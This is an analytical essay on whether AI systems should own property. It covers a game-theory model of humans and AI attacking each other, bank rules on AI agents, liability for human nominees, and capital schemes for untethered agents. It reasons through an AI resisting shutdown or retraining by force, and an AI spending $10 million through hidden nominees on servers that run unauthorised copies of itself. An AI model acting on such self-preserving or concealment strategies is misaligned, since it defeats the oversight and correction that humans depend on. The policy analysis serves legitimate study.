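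They model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently stopping people from getting in the AI's way. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
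| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

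Only the order of the numbers matters, and it depends on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used; every attack destroys something of value; attacking is better than being the only side attacked; and two attacks destroy more than one.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. If people may still make the AI work for them but have to treat it less badly, peace requires that the AI get more than 1,000 by obeying and that humans get more than 3,000 by exploiting it. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, that amount can be divided to meet both conditions. If it yields 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division can meet both. An AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect a right that only cost them money.

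Contracts can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each honoured contract gives each side 3 units, and that the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 contracts, each has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Trade gives an AI an incentive for peace only if the AI has property rights, because otherwise its owner could take the computing power it had earned. An asset ban would therefore remove that incentive. A company such as an A-corp might restore some of it, but the AI would gain less from trade if the company's human owners could take the profits or replace the AI.

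### Trust, patience and the value of human work

Repeated trade does not make peace the only stable outcome. If either side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth T to each side over its whole course. Trading is then the better choice only if the chance that the other side will attack is below

(T − 5,000) / (T − 4,000)

For trading to be worth the risk, two sides that expected to make 1,667 contracts would each have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other would not attack. With 2,000 contracts, each would have to think peace more likely than war. With 5,000, trading would be worth the risk even if an attack were 90 per cent likely. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help to build this trust. If people granted these rights early, while they could still easily have kept all the profits, an AI would have more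 reason to believe that they were sincere.

Peace also requires both sides to care enough about the future. The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that peace required more contracts. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each contract is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one contract a day, a player could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. With one a week, the limit is about 3 per cent a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year would discount much more steeply, so property rights would do little to make it prefer peace unless the law also protected it from replacement.

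Trade also requires people to have something useful to AI. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to look after its servers if it was short of computing power. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve.

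In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi proposes a version in which people would not have to work because they could live off their investments. AI systems would leave those investments alone because seizing them might damage the capital markets they also used. This avoids the problem of human labour but depends on AI systems being unable to take people's property without making their own less secure. Governments have often seized one group's property while protecting that of others, so AI systems might be able to do the same.

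### Whether ownership would make AI too strong

The model fixes the reward for an attack at 5,000 no matter how rich the two sides become through trade, although a successful attacker could presumably take the other side's savings. In response to concerns about growing AI wealth, Salib and Goldstein argue that fighting destroys resources. In their example, a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives them more.

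But the divisions that would keep the peace depend on each side's strength. If property made the AI powerful enough to win nine times out of ten, it could expect to get 72 per cent by fighting, and people could keep at most 28 per cent without giving it a reason to attack. Trade might therefore prevent a war but still leave people with little influence, which is close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

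Salib and Goldstein accept that ownership could raise the risk in one situation. An AI strong enough to threaten people, but not certain to beat them, might use its property to become so powerful that it had nothing left to lose by attacking. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to ownership. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would face heavy fines for breaches. They would also have no right to copy themselves or keep their affairs private.

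Brakel doubts that such penalties would work, because nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system has the same effect as fining a person. The AI Frontiers commentary is more hopeful, for much the same reason as Arbel and colleagues, and suggests that a judge could also cut off a lawbreaking system's computing power. That seems reasonable for a system that plans for the long term, but less so for one that acts on habits favoured by selection, because such a system may not respond to threats at all.

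The main disagreement is about what would happen if AI had no property rights. In the model, war is practically certain without them, so granting them can at worst postpone the war and make it more destructive. Someone who thinks developers can keep AI systems under control, or train them to accept being switched off, has much less reason to take that risk. The evidence for the model comes mostly from human affairs. For example, Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. *From Conflict to Coexistence* notes that almost nobody else has formally modelled how humans and human-level AI would deal with each other.

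Salib and Goldstein also argue against denying property to AI systems that are still weak. They say that a system that lacks only money to become dangerous was never really under control, because it could persuade people to help it or copy itself across the internet. They treat persuasion as a good substitute for ownership, but in the two-channel example it was a poor one, and the ban cut the system's total gain by half. If real systems are similar, a ban could keep some of them from becoming dangerous, or at least delay it.

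### Five points of comparison

The table compares an AI system that lawfully owns assets with one that controls assets only through people.

| | Owns assets | Recruits people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on resources | Loose, because profits can buy more earning power | Tighter, because it needs willing people who have assets or can hold them |
| Visibility | High if accounts must carry its name | Low, because each nominee looks like an ordinary owner |
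| Reversibility | High until it spends the money | Low, because people may stay loyal after a court takes the money |
| Response to penalties | Unknown | Better understood, because people fear fines and prison |
| Transfer to other harms | Money buys anything that is for sale, including help | Skill with people might also work on voters and overseers |

AI that owns assets looks more dangerous than AI that recruits people when judged by the limit to its resources, but less dangerous when judged by visibility and reversibility. However, whether it is easier to see depends on the law. An AI system that is allowed to own property has a reason to register its accounts, because registration lets it go to court if someone cheats it. Under a ban, a system that keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet only it can open still owns assets but is hard to see.

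As far as anyone knows, penalties are more of a problem for AI that recruits people than for AI that owns assets. Prosecutors can offer a nominee a lighter sentence for giving evidence, and many people would accept. But penalties deter the nominee rather than the AI system, which may find another nominee. A devoted nominee may also refuse to give evidence.

It is unclear whether money or skill with people is easier to use for other harms. Money is already useful for almost everything, as the tobacco industry's campaign shows. Skill with people isn't used up when it is exercised, but nobody has established how widely it applies.

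### Ten million dollars held in two ways

Suppose an AI system controls $10 million and plans to spend it on servers that would run copies of itself without its developer's permission. In one version, the law lets AI systems own assets, and the system holds the money in its own account. In the other, twenty nominees each hold $500,000 for it. The figures that follow are invented.

A bank could stop the first system when it applied for the account. After that, the system could receive money without asking anyone. The second system would have to find its nominees. If one in ten of the people it approached agreed and one in a hundred reported it, it would need to approach about 200 people, and the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. But the police might not believe the report, and it might not lead them to anyone who had agreed.

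While the money sits in the account, hardly anyone has a reason to interfere with it. Money held by nominees is less secure. If each nominee had a 5 per cent chance of keeping the money for themselves in a given year, the system would lose $500,000 a year on average, which is expensive but would not stop the plan.

The difference is greatest when the system spends the money. A system with its own account could order the servers within minutes, though its bank might delay such a large payment and the cloud provider might ask what the servers were for. Twenty nominees would each have to place an order, which would probably take days, and any of them could ask questions or warn somebody. But if 95 per cent of them did as the system asked, it could still spend $9.5 million. The cloud provider would also see twenty ordinary customers instead of one AI system placing a very large order.

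Once the authorities discovered the plan, the account would be much easier to deal with than the nominees. One court order could freeze all the remaining money, and the bank's records would show where the rest had gone. To recover the nominees' money, investigators would have to identify each nominee and prove that the money didn't really belong to that person. If they found only half of the nominees, $5 million could stay under the system's control.

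An AI that spends through human nominees gives people more chances to stop its plan before the money is spent, while an AI with its own account is easier to stop afterwards. Nominees are therefore the better safeguard if the harm happens within an hour of the payment, but an account is better if the system needs years of steady spending, because a single order can end that spending.

This assumes that the nominees roughly understand what they are doing. If the system told all twenty that they were investing in an ordinary cloud business, the arrangement would lack both the safeguard of human judgement and an account that a court could freeze.

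### Systems that do both

An AI system that is allowed to own assets can also use them to recruit people, so the owners and recruiters compared so far need not be separate systems. At the median pay on RentAHuman, $10 million would buy 400,000 small tasks. The money could also pay for lobbyists, or for gifts to people who already liked the system. A persuasive system without money can gain control of assets by convincing someone to found the kind of company that LoPucki warned about.

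Customers already reward AI systems that please them, so allowing AI to own assets would probably produce systems that are both persuasive and rich. A ban would make these systems poorer and perhaps somewhat more persuasive. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the danger comes from persuasion alone or from persuasion and wealth together.

In the two-channel example, the ban raised the gain through people from 0.224 to 0.464. If harm is proportional to that gain alone, the ban roughly doubles the harm. That assumption might be realistic for a system whose most dangerous act would be to talk its own safety testers out of their concerns, since doing so takes no money.

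Suppose instead that a system needs both money and helpers to do serious damage, so that harm is proportional to the gain from owning assets multiplied by the gain from working through people. The ban cuts this product from 0.200 to 0.034, reducing harm by 83 per cent. This assumption might be realistic for a system that has to buy equipment and then find people to operate it.

The second result holds only if the ban keeps the system away from assets. If the system can use a company, as in the earlier version of the example, the product falls only to 0.180, and the ban reduces harm by about 10 per cent.

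## How the design of a rule changes which traits it rewards

Besides banning AI ownership or allowing it freely, legislators can restrict AI control of assets, make people answer for what AI systems do, or let AI systems own assets on strict conditions. Under each design, some response is least burdensome for an AI system or its operator, and systems that respond in that way will tend to spread. The response may be useful service, persuasion, concealment, or exit (moving to a place or provider where the rule does not apply).

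| Design | What it forbids or requires | Who can detect a breach | Cheapest response | What this rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on title | No AI system may be a legal owner | Banks and registries | Leave title with the operator | Useful service, or the appearance of it |
| Bar on title and control | People may not let AI decide what happens to assets | Banks, in part | Have a person approve what the system suggests | Mostly persuasion, with some exit |
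| Attribution | A responsible person answers for the system's assets and harms | Whoever bears the loss | Avoid losses that this person would notice | Useful service or concealment |
| Duties on people who act for AI | Nominees must disclose their role or pay for harm | Banks, informers and nominees themselves | Recruit people who do not know or care about the duty | Concealment and persuasion, if the penalty is heavy |
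| Ownership on conditions | AI owners must register and post capital or obey spending limits | Banks and cloud providers | Register, or stay outside the system | Skill at earning money, or exit |

### Bars on title and control

A rule that bars AI systems only from holding legal title is almost impossible to break, because courts and registries refuse to treat an AI system as an owner. It changes little for most of today's systems, whose operators already own everything the systems use and which gain by being useful.

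A bar on control would stop people from letting AI decide what happens to their assets. No state has passed one, but large US banks have imposed something similar on their own customers. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Bank of America wants a human to approve any transfer of money out of an account, and JPMorgan Chase has said it will block agents too. From 14 January 2027, Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* allows agents only through connection methods the bank has approved, and it lists none so far.

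Banks can detect some breaches. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have found personal agents active inside accounts, and Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents attempted transactions that the banks' policies forbid. But a bank can only detect software that accesses the account, so if an agent tells its user what to type, the bank sees an ordinary customer. A bar on control therefore favours agents whose users approve whatever the agents suggest.

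It also blocks some agents that serve their users well. Albu reports that lenders have warned regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. That would cost the banks money, but their customers would gain, much as savers did when they left accounts with capped interest rates for money market funds. Customers who want an agent to handle their money can already go elsewhere. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that the brokerage Robinhood has launched trading by agents and that Mastercard lets approved agents make card payments.

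### Banks' terms for AI agents

Ohio's attribution clause would assign an AI system's assets to the person responsible for it. Banks have used contracts to assign the losses as well. In November 2026 Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if the agent misreads her instructions or exceeds its authority. The same applies to anyone who gets the login through a leak from the agent. The customer must also monitor the agent, although the agreement allows for any protection the law gives her. The section exempts AI tools that Citi provides.

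Other banks have similar terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own. Truist may do the same until the customer changes her login details or tells the bank the agent no longer has permission. Citizens' general digital terms already made customers who share a login responsible for any payment the other party makes, and PNC's *zelle terms of use* barred most sharing of logins for the payment service Zelle. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that in November PNC changed its terms to cover AI agents and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning.

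These terms may not hold up. US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says the limit may not apply when AI agents are involved. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies are unfair.

A customer who pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to choose a careful agent and drop one that loses money, but she sees only her own losses. Suppose an agent loses $500 for one customer in 1,000 each year. That averages 50 cents per customer, and the other 999 notice nothing wrong. A bank with a million customers who use the agent could see about 1,000 losses a year, totalling $500,000. If the bank had to cover them, it would have a strong reason to find the cause.

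Past experience suggests that banks respond to this incentive. Zeltser argues that liability has four times pushed them towards securing customers' devices, and they now check signals such as a customer's browser and typing rhythm. Terms like Citi's give banks less reason to do the same for agents, although banks still want to keep their customers. American Express, by contrast, extends its purchase protection to what cardholders' agents buy, and lets cardholders set spending limits and preferred merchants for those agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. This protection gives the company a reason to find out which agents cause losses, which should help people support the systems that benefit them.

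Citi exempts its own tools, so a developer can spare its users the extra liability by getting Citi to offer the agent. The agent then has to satisfy the bank first, and the bank may not want one that moves idle deposits to a competitor.

### Liability for nominees

An attribution clause like Ohio's may not cover a hired nominee. A separate rule could require anyone who holds assets for an AI system to tell the bank, to pay for harm the system does with those assets, or both.

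Disclosure is the milder duty. A bank could ask new customers whether anyone or anything else will decide how they use the account. Honest nominees would say yes, and prosecutors could charge those who lied without proving any further harm. But a nominee who thinks he is working for an ordinary investment firm cannot disclose that he is working for an AI system.

Liability for harm gives nominees a reason to check what the system is doing, but also a reason to quit. Careful people are likely to quit first. Those who stay may not understand the risk, may be devoted to the system, or may be reckless.

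Suppose 100 people hold assets for AI systems as nominees. Eighty do it for a fee of $40,000 a year and will quit if liability costs them more than that on average. The other twenty will stay and ask no questions, whatever the penalty. A nominee who asks no questions allows one unit of harm a year, while one who checks instructions and refuses the bad ones allows 0.2. Without liability, nobody checks instructions. A moderate penalty costs a careful nominee an average of $20,000 a year, and a heavy one costs $50,000.

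| | No liability | Moderate | Heavy, nobody replaced | Heavy, half of those who quit replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees who check | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Nominees who do not check | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total harm | 100 | 36 | 20 | 60 |
| Harm per nominee | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |

The heavy penalty makes the average nominee more dangerous than the moderate penalty does, but it reduces total harm if the systems cannot replace the people who quit. It leads to more total harm than the moderate penalty only if the systems replace more than a fifth of those people with others who ask no questions. Even if they replace half, the heavy penalty is still better than no liability.

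The example holds the AI systems' abilities fixed, but over time a heavy penalty could make the systems that are best at deceiving people or inspiring devotion more common. These systems would find replacements more easily, which would be a reason to prefer the moderate penalty even if the heavy one worked better at first.

Legislators could try to keep careful nominees by punishing only those who failed to take reasonable care. If courts could tell who was careful, a careful nominee would pay only for the checking, however heavy the penalty. But a 5 per cent chance each year of a mistaken $1 million penalty would cost her $50,000 a year on average, and she would quit. Mistakes therefore limit how heavy a useful penalty can be, for the same reason as in Lo and Zhao's model.

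Immunity would let nominees report the system without incriminating themselves. It would do little to sway a devoted nominee, but it would make deception a less reliable way for the system to keep its nominees.

### How to measure the effect of liability

The banks changed their terms at different times, so researchers could study how people respond to liability for an AI agent by comparing accounts at banks that had already made the change with accounts at banks that had not. If liability mainly makes people careful, losses per account that uses an agent should fall. If it mainly drives careful people away, fewer customers should use agents, and losses per account that still uses one should rise.

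This comparison would need caution. Many customers will not read the terms, and detections could fall because agents had become better at passing for humans. The banks also started blocking agents at around the same time, and the effect of blocking would be hard to separate from that of liability. Most importantly, a customer who uses an agent to manage her own savings is in a different position from a nominee, who holds money for the agent's benefit.

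An experiment could test nominees more directly. Researchers could have an AI agent recruit people to hold small sums, and randomly vary how much of their own fee each person would lose if the agent misused the money. The agent would later ask them to make a payment that clearly broke the rules, and researchers would use the refusal rate to measure how careful the nominees were. The agent would keep recruiting until it had filled a fixed number of places or run out of time, so that researchers could also measure how easily it replaced nominees. It would have to say that it was an AI in one version but could leave this out in another, and comparing the two would show how much it relied on people not knowing.

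Small sums would not reveal how people behave when they risk prison. Court records could help if prosecutors start to bring such cases, especially if the records show how many nominees knew whom they were working for. But they would leave out nominees who were never caught.

### Compulsory capital for agents without an owner

Holding people liable does not help when nobody can find a responsible person. In August 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asked whether untethered AI agents should have to hold assets that a court could seize. They posed this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. They call an agent untethered if there is no practical way to trace its actions to an accountable person or organisation. Its creator may have released it deliberately, died, or hidden behind an empty shell company. Broughel, in *operation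 chokepoint for ai agents*, calls the problem less hypothetical than it sounds, because thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots.

Under such a scheme, an agent would register, post capital and receive a digital credential like an A-corp's, but unlike an A-corp it would not need a human owner. Cloud providers would refuse to sell computing power to an agent without a credential, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it did. Cowen and Pearson borrow the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay the people it harmed, even if nobody knows who owns it.

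The required capital could compensate victims whatever the agent's motives, though money cannot undo some harms, such as the publication of psychiatric records. Deterrence is harder because it works only if the agent cares about keeping its money and cannot abandon its registered identity. As with an A-corp, a fine also cannot take more than the agent has. A higher capital requirement would therefore deter more harm, but it would also push more agents to operate outside the scheme, as strict capital rules can push lending out of banks.

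Insurance could reduce how much money an agent needs. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, the insurer's expected cost would be $100,000 a year, and the agent could pay a premium slightly above that instead of setting aside $10 million. The insurer would also have a reason to study the agent closely. But premiums reward caution only if an agent cannot escape its record by starting again under a new identity.

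Entry is also a problem because an agent must have capital before it can register. It has to earn the money outside the scheme or persuade someone to lend it, so the requirement rewards those abilities before it rewards good conduct. After registration, repeated trade might favour agents with a reputation for honesty. But Cowen and Pearson worry that the agents that most want money would end up with most of it, and that agents might treat fines as a price for breaking the rules. They expect the scheme to work best on agents already inclined to obey the law and to do little about malicious ones.

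Spending limits would address the main danger of ownership in the earlier example, where an AI system with $10 million in its own account could order servers within minutes. With a limit of $50,000 a day, the system would need 200 days to spend the money, so a court would have time to freeze most of it. But Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent could pay a person to open an account on its behalf and act as a legal shield. If the system had twenty such accounts besides its own, each with the same limit, it could spend everything in about ten days, and accounts in people's names might have no such limit.
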